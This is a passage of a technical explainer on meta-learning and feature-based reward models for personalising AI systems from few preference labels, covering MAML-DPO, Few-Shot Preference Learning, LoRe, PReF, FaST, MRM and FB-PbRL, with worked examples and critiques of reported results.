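This search is meta-learning, with a full training run as its inner loop and the search over losses as its outer loop. But it learns a loss function, not a model that adapts quickly to a new objective. The search used one objective at a time and needed that objective's true reward, which nobody has for a new reader. The resulting loss still has to train a policy on the new reader's pairs from an ordinary starting point, and Alfano and colleagues did not test whether this would take fewer than 1,280 pairs. MetaAPO learns how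 much to trust each offline pair while training on a single objective, so it does not learn to adapt to new objectives either. MAML-DPO keeps the DPO loss unchanged and meta-trains the starting weights across many source objectives.

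## Meta-training a starting point that a few gradient steps can adapt

Target-only DPO starts from a reference policy that has not been prepared for the new reader. MAML meta-trains the starting weights and leaves the gradient steps unchanged. It works with any model and loss that gradient descent can optimise, so a developer can apply it to a reward model or to the policy itself.

### The inner and outer updates

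MAML turns the meta-training cycle into two gradient updates. The inner update adapts a copy of the starting weights $\theta$ to the support pairs $S_i$ of source reader $i$. The outer update then moves the starting weights to lower the total query loss of the adapted copies in a batch of readers:

$$\theta_i' = \theta - \alpha \nabla L(\theta; S_i), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \sum_i \nabla_\theta L(\theta_i'; Q_i).$$

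Here $L$ is the preference loss, $\alpha$ is the inner step size and $\eta$ is the outer step size. When the new reader arrives, the developer runs the inner update on that reader's pairs, often several times, and keeps the result.

The outer update is unusual because it differentiates through the inner one. The query loss depends on the adapted weights, and those depend on the starting weights both directly and through the support gradient. The chain rule gives

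$$\nabla_\theta L(\theta_i'; Q_i) = (I - \alpha H_i)\, g_i,$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient of the query loss at the adapted weights. The matrix $H_i$, the Hessian, contains the second derivatives of the support loss at the starting weights. It describes curvature, meaning how fast the gradient changes as the weights move. A model with a million weights has a Hessian with $10^{12}$ entries, so software never builds it and instead computes the product $H_i g_i$ with an extra backward pass. That pass needs the intermediate results of the inner step, so memory use grows with the number of inner steps.

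First-order MAML drops the Hessian and updates the start with $g_i$ alone. Unlike multitask training, it still takes the gradient after adaptation. Finn and colleagues compared the two versions of MAML on image recognition, with five unfamiliar categories and one labelled image of each. Full MAML reached 48.7% accuracy and the first-order version 48.1%. With five images per category, the two were within 0.1 points of each other, and dropping the Hessian made the network computation about 33% faster. Finn and colleagues suggested that the second derivatives are mostly close to zero because networks of this type are almost linear over small regions.

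In another of their experiments, each source objective was a sine wave with its own height and phase, and the network had to reproduce a new wave from a few points. An ordinarily pre-trained network overfitted five points badly, because the source waves had different outputs for the same input. The MAML network could fill in the half of the wave where it had no points. Its starting weights already captured the shape that all the waves share, so it only had to learn the height and phase from the points.

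### Two objectives worked through

A model with a single weight $\theta$ can show how the multitask and MAML starting points differ. Each source objective has the loss $\tfrac12 h(\theta - c)^2$, where $c$ is the best value of $\theta$ and $h$ is the curvature. The steep objective has $h=1$ and $c=2$, and the shallow one has $h=0.2$ and $c=-2$.

Multitask training minimises the mean loss, which means averaging the two optima with weights proportional to $h$:

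$$\theta_{\text{multitask}} = \frac{1 \times 2 + 0.2 \times (-2)}{1 + 0.2} = 1.333.$$

One inner step multiplies the distance to an optimum by $1 - \alpha h$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the step halves the distance to the steep optimum but removes only a tenth of the distance to the shallow one. The loss after the step is $\tfrac12 h(1-\alpha h)^2(\theta - c)^2$, so MAML averages the optima with weights $h(1-\alpha h)^2$, which are 0.25 and 0.162:

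$$\theta_{\text{MAML}} = \frac{0.25 \times 2 + 0.162 \times (-2)}{0.25 + 0.162} = 0.427.$$

First-order MAML loses one of the two factors of $1-\alpha h$ and settles at 0.941.

| Start | Weight | Mean loss before adaptation | After one step | After ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multitask | 1.333 | 0.667 | 0.478 | 0.068 |
| First-order MAML | 0.941 | 0.713 | 0.420 | 0.053 |
| MAML | 0.427 | 0.913 | 0.393 | 0.036 |
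| No source training | 0 | 1.200 | 0.412 | 0.024 |

The multitask start has the lowest loss before adaptation and the highest after it. One step towards the shallow objective moves it only from 1.333 to 1.0, which is still 3 away from the optimum. A start at 0, which uses no source data, does better after one step, so multitask training can produce a worse start than no training at all. Zero is a lucky choice here because it lies midway between the optima, but Finn and colleagues saw a similar effect on simulated running tasks, where a pre-trained policy sometimes adapted less well than a randomly initialised one. First-order MAML gets about two-thirds of the full method's gain over multitask training. The first-order approximation reduces the gain more here than it did on images because the two objectives differ so much in curvature.

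If both objectives had the same $h$, one step would shrink both distances by the same factor, and the multitask and MAML solutions would both be 0. The best start also depends on the number of steps. The MAML start in the table is best for one step. For two steps the best start is −0.71, closer to the shallow optimum, and by ten steps the untrained start at 0 does better than the one-step MAML start. After 50 steps every start in the table has a mean loss below 0.0001. Meta-training is therefore useful when adaptation has few steps and the objectives differ in curvature as well as in optimum.

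Collins, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2020), in *How Does the Task Landscape Affect MAML Performance?*, derived the same weights for linear regression with plenty of adaptation data. They call low-curvature objectives "hard", because gradient descent approaches their optima slowly. For an equal mixture of hard and easy objectives, they found that

$$\frac{\text{multitask error after adaptation}}{\text{MAML error after adaptation}} \approx 1 + \frac{R^2}{r},$$

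where $R$ is the distance between the centre of the hard optima and the centre of the easy ones, and $r$ is the spread of the hard optima. The ratio is 11 when $R^2/r = 10$ but only 1.5 when $R^2/r = 0.5$. MAML gains most when the hard objectives resemble one another and lie far from the easy ones, because a single start can then be near all of them. If they are scattered, no start is close to most of them.

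That result requires many adaptation examples, but the method is meant for people who supply few. With a small support set the inner gradient is noisy, and the noise harms adaptation most on steep objectives, so the best starting point moves back towards their optima. For the two-objective example, Collins and colleagues' formula gives a MAML solution of 0.60 with ten support examples and 1.01 with two, against 1.333 for multitask training. MAML's advantage over multitask training therefore shrinks when examples are very scarce.

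Preference losses can differ in curvature because some pairs of outputs differ more than others. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the curvature of the Bradley–Terry loss along one feature is the average of $p(1-p)\Delta^2$, where $p$ is the modelled probability of the label and $\Delta$ is the difference between the two outputs in that feature. When the model gives both labels equal probability, $p(1-p)$ is ¼. Summaries that differ by 2 units of length then give a curvature of 1, and summaries that differ by 0.9 units give about 0.2. Two readers could have the curvatures in the example just because the company showed one of them pairs that differed more in length.

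### Meta-learning the reward or the policy

Lin and colleagues built both versions, MAML-RLHF and MAML-DPO. The inner loop of MAML-RLHF fits a reward model, so after adapting it to the target language, the developer still has to train a policy against it. MAML-DPO fits the policy itself in the inner loop, so the adapted policy is ready to use.

For robots, Hejna and Sadigh chose to adapt the reward model rather than the policy. Adapting a policy from a few trials faces the optimisation difficulties of reinforcement learning, whereas fitting a reward to labels is ordinary supervised learning. This argument is weaker for language models, because DPO also adapts the policy by supervised learning. In both settings, a reward model can still score unlabelled outputs or movements, but a policy trained on those scores can exploit the model's errors.

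Lin and colleagues measured the computing resources each stage used for BLOOM, a language model with 7.1 billion parameters, on a single H200 processor. They used first-order MAML throughout.

| Stage | Policy: time and peak memory | Reward model: time and peak memory |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-training | 23 hours, 137 GB | 10 hours, 136 GB |
| Multitask training | 23 hours, 129 GB | 8 hours, 132 GB |
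| Adapting to 100 target pairs | 30 minutes, 122 GB | 15 minutes, 115 GB |

The reward model's column shows less compute, but it excludes supervised fine-tuning and the reinforcement learning that turns each adapted reward into a policy. A developer serving eight languages may accept one reinforcement-learning run per language. One run per reader would be hard to justify for a summariser with thousands of readers, though the company could avoid those runs by using the reward model only to choose among several summaries from a shared policy. With 100 target pairs, both meta-trained versions generally beat their counterparts trained only on the target data.

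### Few-Shot Preference Learning

In 2022, Hejna and Sadigh used ten source tasks from Meta-World. Each task had 25 variations in where objects started and where they had to go, giving 250 reward functions. For each variation, they recorded noisy scripted controllers doing the right task, close variants of it and unrelated tasks, and added a little random movement. They then drew 6,000 pairs of clips per variation, for a total of 1.5 million labels, none of which came from a person.

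MAML trained three small reward networks on this data, using 32 support pairs and 32 query pairs per task. On a new task, the robot learned while it collected labels, in a repeating cycle:

1. The robot acts for 5,000 steps.
2. The user compares 8 to 20 pairs of clips, chosen mostly because the three networks disagree about them.
3. The program resets the reward networks to their meta-trained weights and adapts them to every label collected so far.
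4. It recalculates the reward of all stored movement and continues training the policy.

When Hejna and Sadigh skipped the reset in step 3 and let the networks continue from their latest weights, the robot did worse than with the reset but better than with no pre-training. MAML prepares one particular starting point for fast adaptation, and weights already fitted to an earlier session's labels are no longer at that point.

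They compared their method with PEBBLE, a 2021 method that learns the reward from scratch. They gave theirs one-twentieth of the labels that PEBBLE had used: 200 for closing a window or a door, 500 for unlocking a door or pressing a button, 1,000 for opening a drawer and 2,500 for sweeping an object into a target area. On five of the six tasks, the robot eventually did as well as one trained on the true reward. PEBBLE learned nothing useful from so few labels. On three tasks, halving the reduced number of labels made almost no difference. In a separate test, a simulated runner learned a new target speed from about 100 comparisons, while PEBBLE was still far behind after 1,000.

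The twentyfold reduction applies only to target labels. It leaves out the 1.5 million source labels, which PEBBLE did not have. The experiment also had no multitask baseline to separate the benefit of the source data from the benefit of training to adapt. The version without the reset could not separate them either, because it also started from meta-trained weights.

The tests with people used much smaller budgets, ranging from 36 comparisons (moving a point to a goal) to 100 (closing a door). One user who knew the benchmarks well did most of the labelling. The clips that caused the most disagreement among the networks often looked identical to a person, so Hejna and Sadigh chose more of the questions at random and let the user skip some, though skipped questions still counted against the budget. Four people also trained a simulated two-joint arm with 48 comparisons each, and all four got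 better results than with PEBBLE. Performance began to fall when fewer than 75% of a person's labels agreed with the true reward.

Hejna and Sadigh then ran policies trained in simulation, on artificial labels, on a real Franka Panda arm. On two reaching goals, the arm stopped an average of 6.1 and 5.6 cm from the target, compared with 10.5 and 12.9 cm for PEBBLE. When it pushed a block, the average errors were 18.8 and 5.6 cm, compared with 28.0 and 17.3 cm for PEBBLE. All four of their method's averages were still outside their thresholds for success, which were 2.5 cm for reaching and 5 cm for pushing.

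### What later work changed

Later work on robots examined how a few new labels affect the rest of a reward model. In *FLoRA*, Marta, Holk and colleagues (2025) started with a robot that could already close a drawer and added 200 artificial comparisons that favoured closing it from the right. After they fine-tuned every weight of the reward model on these comparisons, only a narrow set of movements had a high reward. The resulting policy avoided the left side, as intended, but might push the table instead of the drawer. Marta and colleagues call this catastrophic reward forgetting.

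Their remedy is to freeze the original weights and learn a small correction, a technique called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). For a weight matrix $W$, the adapted matrix is $W + BA$, where $B$ is tall and narrow and $A$ is short and wide. A layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs has 65,536 weights, but a correction of rank 16, the value they used, has only 8,192. The combined reward for the original task and the new style was on average about 19% higher than the baselines'. One baseline fine-tuned the whole reward model, as Hejna and Sadigh did, but it had no MAML pre-training, so the result does not show that low-rank adaptation beats meta-learning. The aims also differ. Hejna and Sadigh wanted a new objective to replace the old ones, so forgetting the old ones does no harm.

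For language models, MAML-DPO applied the inner-loop updates to the policy instead of the reward, while Cai and colleagues' Meta Reward Modeling still applied them to the reward.

Another line of work deals with source users who pull the start in opposite directions. Yang, Yuan and Yang (2026), in *Collaborative Personalized Preference Alignment for LLMs under Data Deficiency*, consider users who weigh qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness differently. If one user's update mainly improves helpfulness and another's mainly improves harmlessness, averaging them in the outer loop can leave both users worse served. Their method, APO, trains an *aligner*, a small add-on that adjusts a language model's responses, in three stages:

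1. Group the users by which qualities currently fall furthest short of what they want, and then by how the balance between those qualities would have to change.
2. Train a shared start for each group, with DPO losses for the separate qualities and a rule that a user's worst-served quality must not get worse.
3. Refine each start by simulating adaptation to a few examples, as in MAML.

For a new user, the method takes the matching group's starting point and adapts it with 20 examples from that user. In a preliminary test with 15 users, training on each user's 20 examples alone gave a hypervolume of 0.728, while adapting from a shared starting point gave 0.820. Hypervolume measures how good and how varied the achievable trade-offs are. The gain again reflects both the extra data and the training to adapt.

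### Choosing the sources, the step size and the weights

Lin and colleagues tested how much the choice of source languages matters for adapting to French with 100 pairs. They meta-trained BLOOM on one of three groups: four Romance languages; Vietnamese, Indonesian, Arabic and Hindi; or Chinese, Bengali, Malayalam and Kannada. The win rates overlapped within their standard errors, and the group with Vietnamese had the highest average. Using two Romance languages instead of four gave a slightly lower result. Distant source languages can evidently work when people want much the same kind of answer. The experiment did not test the harder case of readers with opposed tastes.

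The proportion of hard tasks in meta-training also matters. Collins and colleagues mixed easy image tasks, which had two categories and ten examples of each, with hard ones, which had twenty categories and one example of each. MAML's accuracy on new hard tasks was 21.7% when 99% of the source tasks were hard, 17.9% when half were, and 11.8% when 1% were. Its accuracy on easy tasks stayed between 84% and 85% throughout. A company with a few readers whose tastes are hard to learn could therefore sample them more often during meta-training, probably with little loss of accuracy for other readers.

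The inner step size $\alpha$ determines how far meta-training departs from the multitask baseline, where $\alpha = 0$. In the two-objective example, $\alpha = 1$ would solve the steep objective in a single step from anywhere, so MAML would start at the shallow optimum and the loss after adaptation would be zero. Larger values overshoot the steep optimum, and above 2 every step moves further away from it. The curvature of a real loss varies by direction, and the steepest direction limits the step size. Hejna and Sadigh learned $\alpha$ during meta-training. Lin and colleagues set it to three or five times the outer learning rate for MAML-DPO.

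They also simulated only one or two inner steps during meta-training, but then used 100 to 200 steps to adapt to 100 target pairs. That mismatch may matter, because in the worked example the best start for one step was no longer the best for ten. However, Finn and colleagues found that a network meta-trained for one step kept improving with more. A developer can test whether the mismatch matters for a particular model by trying several numbers of adaptation steps on source objectives left out of meta-training.

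Adapting fewer weights reduces overfitting and makes each reader's copy smaller, but it also limits the preferences that the copy can express. Hejna and Sadigh could adapt whole networks because theirs had only three layers of 256 units. Lin and colleagues used low-rank adapters for BLOOM. With those adapters and the first-order shortcut, meta-training the policy used about 8 GB more memory than multitask training but took no longer. Multitask training is still a sensible first step, because several image-classification studies found that pre-training without an inner loop worked just as well as meta-training.

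### Signs that meta-training has failed

A starting point can have a higher loss before adaptation and still be the better one. In the worked example, the better start had a loss of 0.913 before adaptation and the worse one 0.667, so a developer who compared the models at that point would discard the wrong one. It is more useful to adapt the meta-trained, multitask and reference models to the support pairs of each source reader kept out of meta-training, and plot the query loss after every step.

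If the meta-trained curve is no lower than the multitask curve at the number of steps planned for real use, the inner loop has added computation without benefit. A nearly flat curve means adaptation is hardly changing the model, perhaps because the inner step is too small or the source readers are too alike. If the support loss falls while the query loss rises, fewer steps or fewer adaptable weights may help. Adaptation can make things worse for some readers even when the average improves, so it helps to plot the readers separately too.

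Hejna and Sadigh gave the reward networks up to 40 adaptation steps to fit 95% of the labels, and switched to a standard optimiser if they failed. If a target regularly needs this switch, it is probably unlike the sources, or its labels are inconsistent. For targets far outside the source distribution, Hejna and Sadigh expect a reward trained from scratch to do better than an adapted one.

Their door-closing experiment with a human user shows how this can happen on a task that looks familiar. The meta-trained reward encouraged the robot to grasp the handle before closing the door. PEBBLE, which had no meta-trained reward, made progress by slamming the arm into the door. Hejna and Sadigh concluded that pre-training had constrained the reward too strongly. A user who is happy with a slammed door would have to use some of the 100 comparisons to undo what the reward model had learned from the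 source tasks.

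## Learning shared reward features and fitting only their weights

Even from a good starting point, MAML-DPO adjusts a very large number of weights using about a hundred labels. A developer can fit far fewer weights by learning a few reward features from other data, freezing them, and then using the new reader's labels only to set how much each feature counts.

### Why a short weight vector needs fewer labels

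A reward feature $\phi_k(x,y)$ scores an output for one quality, such as how short a summary is or how early it gives the outcome. The reward for user $u$ is a weighted sum of $K$ features:

$$r_u(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{u,k}\,\phi_k(x,y) = w_u^\top \phi(x,y).$$

All users share the features and differ only in their weights. The vector $w_u$ is a *task code*, a short vector that tells a shared model which objective to serve. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that the user prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

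$$\sigma\big(w_u^\top \Delta\big), \qquad \Delta = \phi(x,y_1) - \phi(x,y_2).$$

With the features frozen, $\Delta$ is $K$ known numbers for each pair, and finding $w_u$ is ordinary logistic regression. The loss is convex, so it has no poor local minima. A small penalty on large weights keeps them finite when the labels are perfectly consistent.

Suppose two features measure brevity and how early the outcome comes, and both weights start at zero. The new reader prefers a summary that is one unit longer but gives the outcome two units earlier, so $\Delta = (-1, 2)$. A gradient step of size 1 adds half of $\Delta$, which gives weights of $(-0.5, 1)$. The brevity weight now has the wrong sign. In the next pair, the summaries differ only in length and the reader prefers the shorter one, so $\Delta = (2, 0)$. This preference had a probability of 27% under the current weights, so the next step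 adds $0.73\Delta$ and the weights become $(0.96, 1)$. These weights rank both pairs correctly, and the model can use them on any post.

The error in the weights is roughly proportional to $\sqrt{K/n}$, where $K$ is the number of features and $n$ is the number of labels. With five features and fifty labels, $\sqrt{K/n}$ is about 0.3. A full reward model has far more weights than there are labels, so it can memorise the labels.

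This method can only learn objectives within the *span* of the features, the set of rewards that some choice of weights can produce. Suppose a reader dislikes quotations but no feature responds to them. Two summaries that differ only in their quotations then have $\Delta = 0$, so the model predicts 50% whatever the weights are, and more labels do not help. A correlated feature can make matters worse. If the summaries with quotations also happen to be longer, the fit will penalise length instead, which will shorten summaries even of posts that contain no quotations. One warning sign that an objective lies outside the span is held-out accuracy that stops rising with more labels even though the reader answers consistently.

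### LoRe, PReF and FaST

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) builds its features on an existing reward model, which turns each prompt and response into 4,096 numbers before computing a score. LoRe replaces the final scoring step with a matrix that computes several base rewards, and fits this matrix together with the weights of all the source users. For a new user it fits only the weights, which must be non-negative and add up to one, so the user's reward is always a weighted average of the base rewards. The weights can't reverse a base reward, so a user with the opposite taste needs another base reward that reflects it.

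On PersonalLLM, with nine labels from each of 1,000 new users, LoRe predicted 93.3% of choices in the most varied population, compared with 86.5% for the next-best methods. These users were simulated, and their rewards were weighted sums of ten existing reward models, which is the structure LoRe assumes. The gain was smaller for real annotators of Reddit summaries. With 50 labels from each new annotator and 150 from each source annotator, LoRe predicted 66.7% of choices, compared with 64.3% for a single reward model trained on everyone's labels.

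The results for LoRe on PRISM conflict. Bose and colleagues report 71.0% for new users with about four labels each, ten points above the single model. Cai and colleagues reran LoRe and got 63.1%, about a point below the single model. Both teams dropped users with fewer than six dialogues and averaged over 20 random splits. The standard deviations were about one point, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The 71% figure is weak evidence until someone explains the difference.

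PReF, which Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, uses the same weighted sum but allows negative weights. Unlike the final fit to a new user, training the features and weights together is not convex, so it can settle on a poor solution. Doubling every feature and halving every weight also leaves the predictions unchanged. PReF therefore begins with a singular value decomposition of the table of users' choices, which extracts the main patterns of disagreement. This requires several users to have labelled the same pairs. The PRISM dataset has no such overlap, so Shenfeld and colleagues added synthetic labels until each prompt had 50.

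PReF also chooses its questions. After each answer it computes

$$H = \sum_s p_s(1-p_s)\,\Delta_s \Delta_s^\top + \beta I,$$

where $p_s$ is the predicted preference for pair $s$ and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty on large weights. $H$ is large along combinations of features that earlier pairs have tested. PReF then generates two responses that differ along the combination where $H$ is smallest. If every pair so far has differed in length, the next might differ in where the outcome comes. With 15 questions chosen like this, the reward model did as well as with more than 40 random ones. With 40 labels per user, using more than six features brought little improvement.

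Shenfeld and colleagues tested PReF with 28 volunteers, who each made 15 comparisons to fit the weights and 15 more to evaluate the result. The volunteers preferred the personalised answer to GPT-4o's default answer 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 77%. The features came from simulated users with seven simple attributes, and they transferred reasonably well to people. The volunteers did not compare PReF with any other form of personalisation. On PRISM, with a language model as the judge, Shenfeld and colleagues compared both PReF and instructions that participants had written for themselves against unpersonalised answers. The instructions won 61.9% of comparisons, while PReF won 76.7% with five labels and 80.2% with ten.

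FaST needs no source users. Thonet, Kruszewski and colleagues (2025), in *FaST*, start from a fixed questionnaire of fewer than 100 questions, each with three or four possible responses. The method has four steps:

1. GPT-4o reads the questionnaire, without seeing anyone's choices, and names 20 features on which the responses differ, such as humour.
2. A small language model scores every response from 1 to 5 on each feature. The score is an average weighted by the probability the model gives to each number, so a close call between 3 and 4 lands in between.
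3. A convex fit finds the 20 weights that best explain which responses the user picked.
4. The language model generates new responses, the weighted features rank them, and training on the ranked responses follows. Steps like these repeat several times.

The users in these experiments were ten fantasy characters and eight invented readers, and GPT-4o chose their answers. The 20 weights, with the better of two scoring models, predicted 69.4% of the characters' held-out choices and 75.3% of the readers'. A fully trained reward model reached 63.9% and 72.0%. That reward model scored at least 96% on its training data, so it had largely memorised the 50 to 64 answers. Fitting the weights for all eight readers took about seven seconds on a CPU, while training their full reward models took about 50 minutes on a GPU.

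FaST's advantage was less clear when the models generated text. On the characters, the best version of FaST beat the unpersonalised model in 82.1% of comparisons, against 74.9% for ordinary DPO trained on the same answers. On the readers, DPO beat the unpersonalised model in 75.8% of comparisons and the best version of FaST did so in 73.8%. Target-only DPO is therefore competitive even with 50 answers. Each answer carries more information than one preference pair, however, because choosing one response out of four rejects the other three.

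Fitted weights can also extrapolate beyond the options used to fit them. GPT-4o's mild suggestions included few actions that suited one character, an aggressive barbarian called Grog. A judge gave the actions chosen for Grog an average of 2.87 out of 5, and gave the new actions generated by FaST 3.30. The choices showed which direction Grog preferred, and the generated actions could go further in that direction than any option on the questionnaire.

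The performance of these methods relative to others varies by dataset. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) compared LoRe and PReF with variational preference learning (VPL), which encodes a user's pairs into a vector and feeds it to a shared reward model. All three used the same frozen embeddings and about 2.8 million parameters. VPL did best on three recommendation datasets. In the PReF paper's earlier experiments, PReF beat VPL with ten or more answers per user, but not with five. A newer variant, in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026), separates the preferences users share from those that differ between users, so that a developer can inspect each separately.

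### Meta Reward Modeling

LoRe and PReF learn features that fit the source users, but their training never simulates a new user with only a few labels. Meta Reward Modeling (MRM), by Cai and colleagues, adds that simulation. It uses two base rewards, computed from the same kind of embeddings as LoRe's, and a shared initial weighting $w_0$. Meta-training follows the MAML cycle, but the inner loop adapts only a copy of $w_0$ for each source user. It takes one gradient step on 10% of that user's training pairs and leaves the other 90% for the query set. The outer loop takes two users at a time, gives more influence to the one with the higher query loss, and updates $w_0$ and both base rewards.

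For a new user, the base rewards stay frozen and only the two weights change, so a company would store two numbers per user. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) splits each user's pairs in a similar way.

The extra emphasis on hard users multiplies each query loss $L_i$ by

$$\sigma\Big(\frac{L_i - \tau}{\gamma}\Big),$$

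where $\tau$ is a threshold, by default the median loss in the batch, and $\gamma = 0.5$ controls how sharply the weighting changes around it. If two users have losses of 0.9 and 0.5, the threshold is 0.7 and the multipliers are 0.60 and 0.40, so the harder user counts one and a half times as much. Setting the threshold to emphasise only the hardest 10% lowered overall accuracy and didn't help the hardest users either. A high loss can come from an unusual taste or from inconsistent labels, and this weighting cannot tell them apart.

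The table shows the percentage of new users' choices that each method predicted correctly. New users supplied 50 labels each for Reddit TL;DR and only a few each for PRISM.

| Method | PRISM | TL;DR, 100 pairs per source user | TL;DR, 150 pairs per source user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing reward model, no further training | 59.5 | 62.6 | 62.6 |
| One reward model for all users | 64.2 | 67.8 | 68.2 |
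| LoRe | 63.1 | 68.6 | 68.8 |
| SynthesizeMe, which writes a description of each user | 64.5 | 68.0 | 68.0 |
| MRM, older embedding | 64.9 | 69.0 | 69.5 |
| MRM, newer embedding | 65.2 | 69.6 | 69.8 |

MRM's headline score on PRISM, averaged over source and new users, is 65.3%, against 64.4% for the best baseline. But MRM used the newer embedding for that result, while the trained baselines built on embeddings used the older one. With the older embedding, MRM scores 64.9%, which cuts its gain from 0.9 points to 0.5. Cai and colleagues mark only the results with the newer embedding as statistically significant.

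Removing meta-learning from MRM, so that each user's weights train independently, lowers accuracy for new users by 1.8 points to 63.1%. This equals LoRe's accuracy but is lower than that of a single reward model for everyone, so personal weights with a poor starting point can be worse than no personal weights. The full MRM is 0.7 points more accurate than the single model for new PRISM users.

Even that gain may not come entirely from personalisation. Cai and colleagues use the Adam optimiser, whose first step moves each weight by roughly the learning rate, which is 0.001 on PRISM. Unless the base rewards are large, two users' adapted rewards would then rank most pairs in the same order. Accuracy rose as new users supplied more labels, so adaptation has some effect. Scoring the model with $w_0$ unadapted would show how large that effect is.

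The results for the worst-served users on PRISM also need careful interpretation. The first four rows below are measured accuracies for new users with the older embedding. The last row is a calculation of what luck alone would produce if every user had ten test pairs and the model were right 65% of the time for each user.

| | All users | Worst 10% | Worst 20% | Worst 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRM | 64.9 | 37.9 | 43.9 | 53.2 |
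| Without extra emphasis on hard users | 64.5 | 37.2 | 43.5 | 52.7 |
| One network adapted in full, not two weights | 63.8 | 37.2 | 42.8 | 52.5 |
| Without meta-learning | 63.1 | 36.1 | 41.9 | 51.4 |
| Luck alone | 65 | 37 | 44 | 53 |

MRM is wrong more often than right for its worst-served tenth of users. The figures expected from luck alone are almost identical, so small test sets could produce this pattern even if the model served everyone equally well. The extra emphasis on hard users raised accuracy for the worst tenth by 0.7 points, less than the standard deviation between splits. On Reddit TL;DR, each annotator has well over a thousand test pairs, so luck matters little, and MRM also beat the baselines on the worst-served users there. Adapting a whole network with the same meta-training lowered overall accuracy by 1.1 points (third row of the table), which supports fitting only a few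 weights.

These figures all measure how well MRM predicts choices between existing responses. Cai and colleagues did not use it to train a policy or generate text, where errors in a reward fitted to a few labels could do more damage.

### FB-PbRL: features that come with a policy

After fitting the reward weights, a robot normally needs another round of reinforcement learning to learn a policy for the new reward. *Zero-shot reinforcement learning* avoids this by training policies for a whole family of rewards in advance. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) combines this approach with preference labels in a method called FB-PbRL.

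The method rests on the *successor measure* $M^\pi(s,a,s')$. This is the expected number of future visits to state $s'$ if the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows policy $\pi$, with later visits counting for less. At a discount factor of 0.98, a visit ten steps from now counts as 0.82 of a visit. The value of an action is then the reward of each state multiplied by its expected visits:

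$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s'} M^\pi(s,a,s')\, r(s').$$

The successor measure describes where the robot goes and doesn't depend on the reward. The "FB" in the name stands for forward and backward representations, two networks whose product approximates the measure, relative to how often each state occurs in the log:

$$M^{\pi_z}(s,a,s') \approx F(s,a,z)^\top B(s').$$

$B$ describes a state as a destination. $F$ describes where the robot will go if it follows the policy with task code $z$. Putting this product into the sum gives

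$$Q(s,a) = F(s,a,z)^\top z, \qquad z = \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[B(s)\,r(s)\big],$$

with the average taken over the recorded states. The same vector therefore summarises the reward and selects the policy, which takes the action with the highest $F(s,a,z)^\top z$. Pre-training uses five million recorded steps and no rewards. Half of its task codes are random directions, and the other half are the $B$ vectors of recorded states. Each code has only 50 or 100 numbers.

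If the true reward is available, a developer can compute $z$ directly. To find it from comparisons, Yang and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of the numbers in $B$. Pre-training keeps those numbers uncorrelated and equally scaled across the log, so the reward weights and $z$ are approximately the same vector. Let $b^+$ and $b^-$ be the averages of $B$ over the preferred and rejected clips. The loss is

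$$L(z) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{e^{z^\top b^+}}{e^{z^\top b^+} + e^{z^\top b^-}}\right] = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(z^\top(b^+ - b^-)\big)\big].$$

The first form is a contrastive loss, like those that train image networks to give related pictures similar representations. The second is the same logistic regression that fits a reader's feature weights. Yang and colleagues say the method has no reward model. It trains no separate reward network, but $B(s)^\top z$ is a linear reward. The fit is convex while $B$ is frozen and $z$ can take any value, but the implementation rescales $z$ to a fixed length after each step.

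The best $z$ may be unlike the task codes that pre-training covered well. FB-PbRL therefore fine-tunes in a loop:

1. Update $F$ and $B$ on recorded movement, with the current $z$ as the task code.
2. Update $B$ and $z$ on the preference pairs with the contrastive loss.
3. Update the policy to suit the new $F$, $B$ and $z$.

Yang and colleagues tested this on simulated bodies from the DeepMind Control Suite. The logs came from an exploration algorithm that pursued no particular task, so imitating them would not solve the tasks. A program labelled 2,000 pairs of 200-step clips by comparing their true rewards. The table gives the average score over four tasks in each domain.

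| Domain | Best offline baseline | FB with a separate reward model | FB-PbRL, search for $z$ only | FB-PbRL with fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 313.4 | 536.6 | 423.7 | 621.7 |
| Walker | 253.8 | 600.6 | 533.4 | 762.9 |
| Quadruped | 631.1 | 714.1 | 663.4 | 846.9 |
| PointMass | 337.5 | not tested | 69.1 | 570.8 |

Two Cheetah averages in the paper do not match the task scores beside them. The paper reports 344.7 for the search without fine-tuning, but the four task scores average 423.7. It reports 200.9 for the baseline OPPO, but those scores average 250.7. Neither correction changes which method is best. For Walker with fine-tuning, another comparison in the paper gives 794.5 instead of 762.9.

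Most of the improvement on Walker came from reward-free pre-training. Adding a conventional reward model to the pre-trained networks raised the score from 253.8 to 600.6, and the contrastive search with fine-tuning added another 162 points. On PointMass, where a dot has to reach a goal in a four-room maze, the search for $z$ scored far below the best baseline when the features were frozen, but fine-tuning fixed this.

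Two thousand labels is still a lot for one person to provide. In a variant where all the pairs came from 400 short clips, cutting the labels from 2,000 to 200 lowered the average Quadruped score by only about 10%. With up to 20% label noise on the original 2,000 pairs, FB-PbRL beat every offline baseline on Quadruped.

Yang and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the policy falls short of the best one. One part of the bound shrinks with more labelled pairs, but is larger when $z$ is longer or when the clips hardly differ along some feature. A separate term for pre-training errors remains no matter how many labels there are.

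Such an error occurs in PointMass, where FB-PbRL scored 6.2 on the goal in the bottom-right room, while the baseline CLARIFY scored 78.2. The log contains very few visits to that room. Yang and colleagues checked whether the frozen features could express each task's reward, and the bottom-right goal had the smallest prediction error of all 16 tasks, at 0.0004. This is weak evidence that the features can express that reward, because the reward is zero almost everywhere in the log and predicting zero would also give a small error. A better check would measure the error on the few states where the reward is high.

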